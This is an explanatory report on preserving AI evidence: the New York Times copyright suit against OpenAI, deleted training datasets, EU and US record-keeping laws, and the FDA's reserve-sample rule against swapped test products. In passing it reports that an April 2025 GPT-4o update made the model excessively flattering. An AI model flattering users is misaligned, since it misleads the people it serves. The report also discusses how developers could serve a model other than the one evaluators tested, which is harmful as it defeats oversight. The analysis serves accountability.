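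The publishers rejected the offer, and Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He ruled it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). He did not find that users had done this.

The general duty ended on 26 September, after four and a half months, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the publishers had named, many of them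 apparently news sites. This last requirement resembles OpenAI's proposal in May to preserve the chats of specific users if the publishers had evidence against them. The agreement did not change the parties' duties under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, questioned OpenAI's privacy argument in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." Storing less data would protect users better than a court filing, but it would also leave courts and auditors with less to examine.

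### Twenty million chats

Preserving the logs did not give the publishers access to them. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, which they accepted as a first step. OpenAI then refused to hand over all 20 million, although it had already removed users' identifying details from them.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she wrote that it had either changed its mind or never intended to hand them over, and that "neither bode well for OpenAI". The publishers called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" (News Plaintiffs, 2025). In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that Wang had accepted that users' privacy concerns were "sincere", and argued that disclosing so many logs was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

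Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretaps, but he held that ChatGPT users have a weaker privacy interest because they give their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found no rule that a court must choose the least burdensome way to produce evidence. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) warns other companies that offering to search their own data and hand over the results can look like an attempt to keep control, because the other side can't check the search tools or the matching rules. An auditor has the same problem when a developer runs the tests itself.

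### Chats from before the filter

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. The chats dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reciting protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

MediaPost reports that the publishers allege OpenAI added "blocks and filters" aimed specifically at their articles after they sued. Such a filter would be a sensible repair, and it can prevent copying without removing any memorised text from the weights. But with the filter in place, an expert who tests ChatGPT today can't find out what it gave users in 2023, so old records would be the best evidence of its earlier behaviour.

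The logs only cover what users asked, though. If nobody asked for a particular article in 2023, an expert can't tell from the logs whether the model would have reproduced it word for word. To find out, the expert would need the weights, the system prompt and the filters from that time.

Most of the 88 million chats seem to have survived because OpenAI's own engineers wanted them. According to the publishers, the company ran an internal project called Giraffe to study how its models regurgitated training text. By June 2023 it had collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations for the project and removed personal details from them. A second set held 10 million, and the two sets appear to be the 88 million chats that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce.

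OpenAI had opposed producing them, calling them "non-representative" and "incomplete". In May 2026 it said that the publishers had been able to inspect the 78 million since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had not withheld them completely, but it is hard to see why it had fought so long over data the publishers could already inspect.

### The accusations

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their public filing blacks out much of the key testimony, so outsiders can check only part of it.

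The publishers say that after The Times sued, OpenAI deleted billions of consumer chats and nearly all logs from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. They also say it compressed tens of billions more chats, which made them unsearchable. The complaint about compression is weaker, because the compressed chats still exist and Rule 37(e) applies only to information that can't be restored or replaced.

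The more serious charge is that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's order. The publishers say these deletions removed over a million, or 5%, of the 20 million chats selected for the sample, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a "processing error". The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, although 5% plus 731,402 chats is just under 9%.

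The publishers also claim that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided that it would be hard, and "took no steps". That is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 agreement the publishers signed, which refers to "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI may have preserved some logs and not others. In February 2026 Wang said there was still "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied, according to a transcript the publishers quote.

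OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, after using an AI tool to make 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per chat. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

Finally, the publishers accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. In September 2024 OpenAI's lawyer said the company had no efficient tools for searching its training data, so the publishers' experts spent months searching the data themselves in a secure room in San Francisco. In May 2025 an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, declared that the company had no mechanism that could search "a large dataset of output logs" for specific content. The publishers say that the Giraffe project had already searched both the training data and output logs. They learned this when Monaco testified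 again in April 2026. Wang had found his first deposition inadequate, partly because of his lawyers' objections.

#### The penalties requested

The publishers want the court to:

1. Bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, while letting the publishers use them for limited purposes.
2. Find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use and reproduction of the publishers' articles.
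3. Forbid OpenAI to argue otherwise.
4. Tell the jury that these findings are binding.
5. Make OpenAI pay the legal and expert fees that its conduct caused.

The second request goes well beyond an ordinary adverse inference, which a jury may be free to reject. Granting it would largely settle how much ChatGPT copied in its answers, though OpenAI could still argue that training on the articles was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission.

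Wang's order helps the publishers because it lets them seek sanctions under Rule 37(b) as well as Rule 37(e). Under Rule 37(e), they would need to prove intent before the court could presume that the missing logs were unfavourable. Rule 37(b), which applies when a party disobeys a court order about evidence, allows a court to treat disputed facts as established, and the publishers cite a decision under which ordinary negligence can be enough. A clear order to preserve evidence can therefore matter even if the duty to preserve it already existed.

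The publishers also rely on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That argument is stronger for false statements than for lost logs, because the committee that drafted Rule 37(e) said courts should not use inherent power to get around the rule.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded in mid-August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions of evidence in American legal history. It also argued the publishers had mischaracterised events and were treating routine practices in a hard-fought case as violations (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

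In earlier filings, in May 2025, OpenAI said it was "unequivocally false" that it had targeted deletions in response to the litigation. It argued that users had chosen to delete their chats, that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve evidence, and that the publishers had suffered no harm. It also said it had already begun to keep some ChatGPT logs in a separate database, but would have to rebuild parts of its systems to keep everything.

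OpenAI had disclosed in the same month that it could run simple text searches on the last 30 days of chats. It said older chats were in compressed storage and could not feasibly be searched for all the publishers' articles. A prepared set of 78 million chats is about 0.13% of the 60 billion in the whole archive, so a tool that worked on the set might well have failed on the archive. But Monaco's statement covered any "large dataset", and 78 million chats would seem to qualify. The publishers call OpenAI's distinction "semantic gamesmanship".

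Replacing the chats may have done less harm than their number suggests. At the publishers' estimated rate of 0.006%, a million chats would include about 60 relevant ones. If the deleted chats were twice as likely as ordinary ones to be relevant, replacing them would have reduced the number of relevant chats in the sample from about 1,260 to 1,200, or by 5%. The harm would have been much greater if the replacements had changed the mix of chats. The publishers say this happened with chats that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT looks up web pages and uses them in its answer. Those chats matter because the older sets of 78 million and 10 million contain none.

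In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses The Times of secretly deleting evidence of its use of OpenAI's models. The publishers say that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results in November 2024. OpenAI replies that The Times had requested the change that caused this and only needed to run its searches again.

MLex's *Microsoft says sanctioning OpenAI in US copyright suit would spur 'spillover prejudice'* (2026) reports that the publishers did not seek sanctions against Microsoft, but that Microsoft warned of "spillover prejudice" if the court sanctioned OpenAI. A jury that hears binding findings about ChatGPT's output might also hold them against Microsoft.

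The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. OpenAI's selective list of events in the case, last updated with an entry for 30 October 2026, includes no decision. On 4 September, OpenAI asked Stein in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) to decide the publishers' claims in the company's favour without a trial.

### The deleted book datasets

The authors' dispute concerns two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, which OpenAI deleted in 2022. The authors say the datasets contained books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. They did not sue until 2023, so the deletion was spoliation only if OpenAI could already expect a lawsuit.

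OpenAI's reasons for the deletion therefore matter. It first said it deleted the datasets because it was no longer using them. It later claimed that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered its reasons. In November 2025 Wang ruled that OpenAI could not give a reason and then call that reason privileged, and ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it would appeal.

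Privilege could also be a problem for OpenAI. If its lawyers had advised it to delete the books because authors might sue, that advice would be evidence that the duty to preserve had already begun, like the emails marked as legal advice in *Zubulake*. Seeking legal advice about old files would not be enough to show this, because a company can do that without expecting a lawsuit.

OpenAI also argued that deleting a file does not infringe copyright. This is true, since deletion makes no copy, but the reasons for a deletion may show what a company knew about its earlier copying. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement and up to $30,000 otherwise. The authors might therefore benefit from the messages even if the deletion broke no duty to preserve evidence.

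The publishers' July filing says that the authors planned to file a separate spoliation motion about the book data before the motions for judgment without a trial. Unlike the publishers, the authors would first have to show that OpenAI had a duty to preserve the data, because in 2022 no court had ordered it to keep the books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the other large case about pirated books, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from Library Genesis and another pirate library. The destruction was subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence, so the settlement did not allow Anthropic to destroy files needed in another case. The parties also compiled a list of about 480,000 books covered by the settlement, which will remain as a record of much of what the files contained. The settlement did not require Anthropic to destroy its models.

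### GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while defending wrongful-death lawsuits over the model's conversations with users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide.

His conversations can show what ChatGPT told him. To find out whether it would have responded the same way to other vulnerable users, or whether its safeguards weakened in long conversations, an expert would have to run the model. The expert would need the version of GPT-4o that was in use on the relevant dates, because OpenAI changed the model without changing its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The expert would also need any stored information about the user that ChatGPT drew on.

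OpenAI can keep copies of GPT-4o's weights after retiring the model, and as a defendant it already has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. But the orders in the New York copyright case would not help the families, because those orders cover only output logs. It is unclear whether any court has ordered OpenAI to keep GPT-4o's weights, or whether the company has agreed to keep them. An order listing each version and its settings would protect the families better than the general duty, because OpenAI could not later claim that it had misunderstood which version to keep.

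## What must developers keep by law, and what follows if they do not?

A statute can require a developer to keep records from the day it releases a model, whereas a court can order a company to preserve evidence only after somebody has sued. Laws in Europe and the United States do require such record-keeping for documents and logs, but none of the laws discussed below requires a developer to keep a model's weights.

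| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months | The same |
| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models | Every version of the model's documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market | None of its own |
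| California's SB 53 | Unredacted originals of published safety documents | 5 years | $1 million per violation, but perhaps not for this one |
| New York State's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety documents | Probably 5 years | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The published summary of the latest bias audit | Until 6 months after the last use of the tool | $500, then $1,500 for each later violation |

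### Ten years of documents, six months of logs

The broadest duties come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. It treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. The developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe the design, the training data, the test methods and any changes the developer has made since, and it must include signed and dated test reports. *Article 18* of the Act requires the developer to keep all this for ten years.

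An investigator in 2035 could therefore read what the developer tested in 2028 and what result it reported, but she couldn't repeat the test, because the developer doesn't have to keep a copy of the old model. She might still discover a swapped model from the file if the developer wrote the test report and the list of changes honestly. For instance, the report might cover version 3 while the list shows that customers were using version 4.

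Developers can delete the logs much sooner. The EU AI Act's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires them to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For most systems, the Act doesn't require the log to record every input and output. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant in January, and in September she reads that the tool disadvantages women. If the developer kept its logs only for the minimum period, it deleted the record of her case in July. She could argue that a hiring tool needs a longer period because people take time to notice discrimination, but data protection law gives the developer a reason to delete personal records early.

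Neither duty applies yet. The EU had planned to start them in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force delay them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as toys. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

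Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until the developer significantly changes their design. A developer could therefore have to keep these records, or none of them, depending on whether a round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change.

#### General-purpose models

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the file to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. The Act sets no period for the developer to keep the file, but a developer from outside the EU usually needs a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years.

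The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, is more exact. Developers that sign it promise to keep earlier versions of the model's documentation when they update it. They also promise to keep descriptions of their safety evaluations for ten years and records of serious incidents for at least five. An outsider with all the versions can see what the developer reported at each stage, rather than only its latest account. The code isn't binding, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

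### What the European Commission can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 92* of the EU AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to test general-purpose models itself. It can do this if a developer's documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a risk that could affect the EU as a whole. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, up to and including "all levels of access granted to employees". With the weights, its experts could in principle use fine-tuning to check whether an ability that seems missing has only been suppressed.

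The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them. But the developer's servers may then hold no record of the tests, so the Commission has to keep a careful record of its own.

The rules are weak at ensuring that the version evaluated is the one the developer serves. The Commission must issue a decision that sets a deadline for access before it evaluates a model, so the developer has notice and could update the model first. The chapter on evaluations does not require the developer to keep the tested model afterwards or to continue serving it. The decision can set "conditions" for access, and the Commission might use these to demand a hash of the weights or to forbid changes during its tests. It is less clear that such a condition could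 bind the developer after the evaluation ends.

The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The grounds are urgent risks of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and the regulation doesn't list the loss of evidence among them. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer gave it incomplete or misleading information, but it may need the old model to show that information about that model was misleading.

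A developer that refuses evaluators access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual turnover, or up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. This gives developers a strong reason to grant access. But the Act does not require the Commission to presume anything about a model that the developer no longer has.

### State and city laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of very large models, with the heaviest duties on those that earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), they must then keep the unredacted material for five years.

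The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The penalty clause in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make false statements or break their own framework. It doesn't expressly cover a developer that loses the unredacted originals, so such a developer could argue that no fine applies. The attorney general would also have trouble proving a statement false if a developer reported that a model couldn't help with a cyberattack and has since overwritten the model.

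An earlier California law, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, and to do so again before releasing a substantial modification. A writer can use this documentation to learn what kinds of data a developer used, but she can't learn from a general description whether the data included her novel.

New York State came closer to a rule on repeatable tests. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. The details had to be sufficient for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. Those records would still not have been enough to repeat the tests, because an outsider would also need the model.

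The requirement does not appear to have survived the negotiations with the governor, and neither did the independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit whose report the developer would have kept for the life of the model plus five years. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law has no third-party audit and sets lower fines than the original proposal. But it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which at least alerts the state while the model probably still exists. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More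 Closely with California* reports that the law now resembles SB 53, so the records it protects are again documents, not weights.

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, puts its duties on the employer that uses the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the yearly bias audit and the date it began using the tool. It does not have to keep the version the auditor tested, or show that it is still using that version. It may not even be able to keep a copy, because the tool usually runs on the developer's computers.

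Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29, or $44,000 in all. But for most employers, the risk of a fine has been low. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

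### When missing evidence counts against the developer

Unlike a fine, which goes to the state, a rebuttable presumption helps an injured person prove a case. The court takes a fact as true until the developer disproves it, so if neither side can show what an old model was like, the developer loses on that point.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, contains several presumptions of this kind. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A claim works as follows:

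1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the product was defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
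5. The developer can rebut either presumption.

The user who ended up in hospital after a chatbot told him that two medicines were safe together might sue in France instead of New York. He has a log of the conversation and would ask for the March weights. If the developer had them and refused to hand them over, the court would presume a defect. The user wouldn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything, whereas under the American federal rule he would.

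If the developer overwrote the weights on 24 March, the claimant's position is weaker. Evidence that no longer exists is arguably not at the developer's disposal, and the directive has no separate rule on evidence a defendant has destroyed. Read literally, the directive treats a developer that refuses to hand over a model more harshly than one that has erased it. A national court could still hold the erasure against the developer under its own rules of evidence, which differ between countries.

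A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it, especially because of technical complexity. A missing model would help the user show that difficulty, but he would still need evidence that a defect was likely, such as similar answers to other users.

A court also presumes a defect if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties begin in December 2027, a court may therefore presume that a high-risk system is defective if it keeps no logs and injures someone. It is less clear whether the presumption would apply if the developer installed logging but deleted the logs too early.

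The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or copyright, so neither the rejected job applicant nor the novelist could use it.

#### The presumption that the EU abandoned

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have let a court order the developer of a high-risk system to preserve and disclose evidence. If the developer disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was meant to prove. The claimant wouldn't have had to show intent, but the developer could have rebutted the presumption.

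Even this proposal had a gap. The presumption would have applied only to a developer that disobeyed an order, so one that retrained its model the day before the order arrived would have avoided it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement.

#### The developers' objections

Technology companies and their trade associations opposed much of this. They argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, that claimants would sue to search through a company's files, and that a presumption based on complexity reverses the burden of proof for AI, since almost every AI product is complex.

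The rules on plausibility and proportionality are a fair answer to the first two objections. A court can also appoint an expert to examine the model without giving the claimant a copy. The third objection is stronger. The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, but judges in 27 countries may disagree about how likely it has to be. The alternative is to leave the burden of proof on a person who has never seen the model and cannot preserve it.

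How well a presumption deters destruction depends on how easily the developer can rebut it. Let r be the probability that the developer would lose if the court saw the old model, and s the probability that it could rebut the presumption without it. The developer gains by withholding the model if

r > 1 − s

If a developer can rebut the presumption 40% of the time, it does better to withhold any model that would make it lose the case more than 60% of the time. The developer's own test reports are the most obvious way to rebut the presumption, but a court can't check them without the model. If courts gave such reports little weight, rebuttals would succeed less often and fewer developers would gain by withholding a model.

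### Presumptions about training data

Two bills would apply the same idea to copyright. Under the American TRAIN Act, which senators reintroduced in July 2025, a copyright owner could obtain a subpoena from the clerk of a federal court if she believed in good faith that a developer had used her work. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records sufficient to identify them with certainty. If it failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied her work.

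This would change a dispute like the one over OpenAI's deleted book datasets. The authors suing OpenAI must first show that it expected a lawsuit when it deleted the books. Under the TRAIN Act, a developer that could no longer produce adequate records would probably face the presumption, whatever its reasons for deleting them. The presumption would settle only whether the developer had copied the work, and the developer could still argue that the copying was fair use.

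The French bill, which senators introduced in December 2025, would not require a subpoena. A court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if a clue from the system's development, deployment or output made the use plausible. A chatbot's recital of a page from a novel would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether a positive result from a membership test would.

Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 novels, and the novelists use a test that flags 6% of the training texts and 1% of the others. This is about the best average result Ertan and colleagues found. The test would flag 6 of the 100 novels the developer used and 9 of the 900 it didn't. If a court accepted a flag as a clue, the developer would have to disprove 15 claims, 9 of which would be false.

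Developers object that the bill would make them prove a negative, and they are right about a developer that has only the finished model, because no one can prove from the weights that a book was absent from the training data. A developer that kept the dataset could search it for the nine novels and show that they weren't there, at least if a court trusted the records. It could not rebut the six correct claims without falsifying those records. The rule would therefore reward developers for keeping honest records, which at present can only hurt them in a copyright case.

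The burden would fall more heavily on small companies, though. A large company can store and index everything it collects, but a small one that fine-tunes somebody else's model may have no records of the original training. Without a contract entitling it to the first developer's records, it would face a presumption about decisions it had no part in.

### Access before release in the United States

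The American government has relied more on early access than on records. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear in late July how the reviews would work, which models they would cover and whether the framework was really voluntary.

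Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says that in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

No publicly known rule in the framework requires a developer to release the version that the government tested, and thirty days is ample time to fine-tune a model. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration had refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't find out whether the government keeps even a hash of the tested weights.

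A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These auditors will see only the model versions that their contracts cover, so whether anyone keeps a copy could depend on the contract.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can protect evidence more directly. In 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's standard instructions for such demands require a company to suspend routine destruction of anything relevant to the investigation, and a company that destroys records to obstruct the investigation can face criminal charges. These rules should cover the weights of a model under investigation, but only if the weights still exist when the demand arrives.

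The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition software it had developed with users' photographs. Such an order stops a company from profiting from data it should not have used, but nobody can examine the software afterwards. A regulator that also wants the software to remain available for examination has to decide, before the company deletes it, who will keep a sealed copy and for how long.

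#### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would go furthest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

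Evaluators who work at the company are more likely to notice a new version than an auditor who visits once a year. They could also compare the model they tested with the one the company released, if the company let them see both. But neither account of the draft mentions a duty to keep the tested model, and an evaluator's memory would be a poor substitute for it in a lawsuit five years later. Most of the measures would start only 18 months after the draft became law, by which time a developer might have replaced its current models several times.

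Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards, but its July 2026 version does address what counts as substantially modifying a model, which matters for every audit. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set the criteria, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

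Those criteria would be hard to write. If they depended on how much computation the developer used, a short fine-tuning run might not count, even though a single step of fine-tuning can bring back suppressed knowledge. If every change to the weights counted, a developer would have to report each minor repair. Criteria based on behaviour would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to run both the old and new models to compare them.

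## How do other industries stop companies swapping the tested sample?

Since 1990, American drug regulators have required anyone who tests certain medicines to keep some of the product they tested. The rule followed a scandal in which makers of generic drugs passed tests by secretly submitting a competitor's product.

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name drug. To get it approved, the maker, called the sponsor, usually has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the two drugs are bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient from each at the same speed. Typically, volunteers take both drugs at different times and a laboratory measures how much of the ingredient is in their blood. The sponsor normally hires an outside laboratory and sends it both drugs.

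### Brand-name medicine in generic capsules

Vitarine Pharmaceuticals was supposed to test its own version of Dyazide, SmithKline's blood pressure drug. Instead, it sent the laboratory real Dyazide inside Vitarine capsules, according to Citeline's *PARs GENERIC VERSION OF MAXZIDE RECALLED JULY 24 DUE TO SAMPLE SWITCH*. The laboratory therefore compared Dyazide with itself and never tested the drug Vitarine planned to sell. Vitarine later admitted the substitution and withdrew its product.

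Bolar Pharmaceutical did the same with its own version of Dyazide. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*, a Baltimore laboratory called PharmaKinetics had already become suspicious of Bolar in 1982. Its staff looked at four batches of tablets that were supposed to be Bolar's version of the psychiatric drug Mellaril, doubted that they were, and refused to test them. Bolar then sent tablets that looked genuine, and the FDA eventually approved the drug. The FDA found the laboratory's letter to Bolar only seven years later, during a fraud investigation.

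The same laboratory later helped Bolar hide a substitution. One of its former executives pleaded guilty to letting two Bolar executives switch samples of the Dyazide copy there just before FDA investigators visited in June 1989 (Pink Sheet's *BOLAR VITARINE AND EXECS RAISFELD AND JORDAN INDICTED FOR CONSPIRING TO FIX*). A third company, Par, gave an FDA investigator a sample from current production during an inspection, when the investigator had asked for one from a completed study. The FDA examined 12 generic drug makers and found only two free of problems (Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*).

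### The reserve sample rule

The FDA issued an interim rule in November 1990 and a final one in April 1993. FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) sets out the procedure:

1. The sponsor sends the laboratory enough of both products for the study and for a reserve. It may not set the reserve aside itself.
2. The laboratory divides the supply at random into a part for the study and a part for the reserve, which stays in the sponsor's original containers.
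3. The laboratory stores the reserve away from the testing area and limits access to it. It can pay an independent third party to do this, but it may not send the reserve back to the sponsor. If the laboratory closes, the reserve goes to an independent third party.
4. The laboratory keeps the reserve for at least five years after the FDA approves the drug, or after the study ends if the FDA doesn't approve it.
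5. The FDA can collect the reserve at any time. If the sponsor or laboratory refuses, the FDA can reject the application or withdraw an approval.

The clinic chooses at random which samples to keep, which prevents a sponsor from sending one product for testing and another for storage. In an example from the FDA's 2004 guidance, *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples*, a clinic receives 40 boxes, each with one tube of a generic skin cream and one of the brand-name cream. It uses 30 boxes and keeps 10 in reserve. Suppose the sponsor had secretly filled the generic tubes in 30 boxes with the brand-name cream. If the sponsor could choose the reserve, it would pick the other 10 boxes and the FDA would find nothing wrong. If the clinic chooses at random, the chance that it keeps exactly those 10 is about 1 in 848 million.

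A sponsor could still fill every tube with the brand-name cream, but then the reserve samples would contain it too. FDA chemists can tell the products apart because generic drugs usually contain different binders, fillers and other inactive ingredients. These differences remain detectable after the expiry date, as the FDA told companies that said old samples would be useless.

The reserve has to be large enough for the FDA to repeat all of a manufacturer's pre-release tests on a batch five times. The FDA uses this figure only as a yardstick and doesn't intend to run those tests. It wanted enough material to check the product's identity and, if necessary, repeat the whole study. It estimated that the rule would cost about $100,000 a year for 360 applications, or less than $300 each, nearly all of it for buying extra brand-name medicine. The FDA refused to grant waivers, even for expensive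 drugs.

#### Smaller samples

Companies continued to complain that the required quantities were burdensome and expensive. For tablets and capsules, they had to keep up to 300 units each of the generic and the brand-name drug. In 2020 the FDA reduced this to 30, because newer tests destroy less material and can identify a drug from a smaller sample (RAPS's *FDA trims reserve testing quantity requirements*).

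The FDA's current policy, *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024), asks for a total of 30 single-dose units, or 3 multi-dose units such as tubes or inhalers, across all the sites of a study in people. But each site must keep at least one unit from every shipment it uses, since a sponsor could switch products between shipments. A study with ten sites and five shipments to each must therefore keep at least 50 units of each product. The policy requires much less material than before. The five-times rule is still in the regulations, but the FDA generally doesn't enforce it against companies that keep these smaller amounts.

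The five-year period has not changed. *AAM seeks clarity, leeway in BA/BE studies guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reported that a trade association for generic drug makers asked the FDA in 2024 to waive the five-year period once a facility had passed inspection. The FDA had rejected shorter periods in 1993 because questions about a study can arise after approval.

#### When samples are missing

*Overview of Reserve Samples* (Yeh, 2022) describes a study in which the sponsor told a clinic to keep reserve samples from the first two shipments but not the third, so FDA inspectors could not verify which products the volunteers had taken in part of the study. However, the clinic had sent its used and unused supplies from the third shipment to an independent storage company. The FDA examined these and accepted them as a partial substitute for the missing reserve samples.

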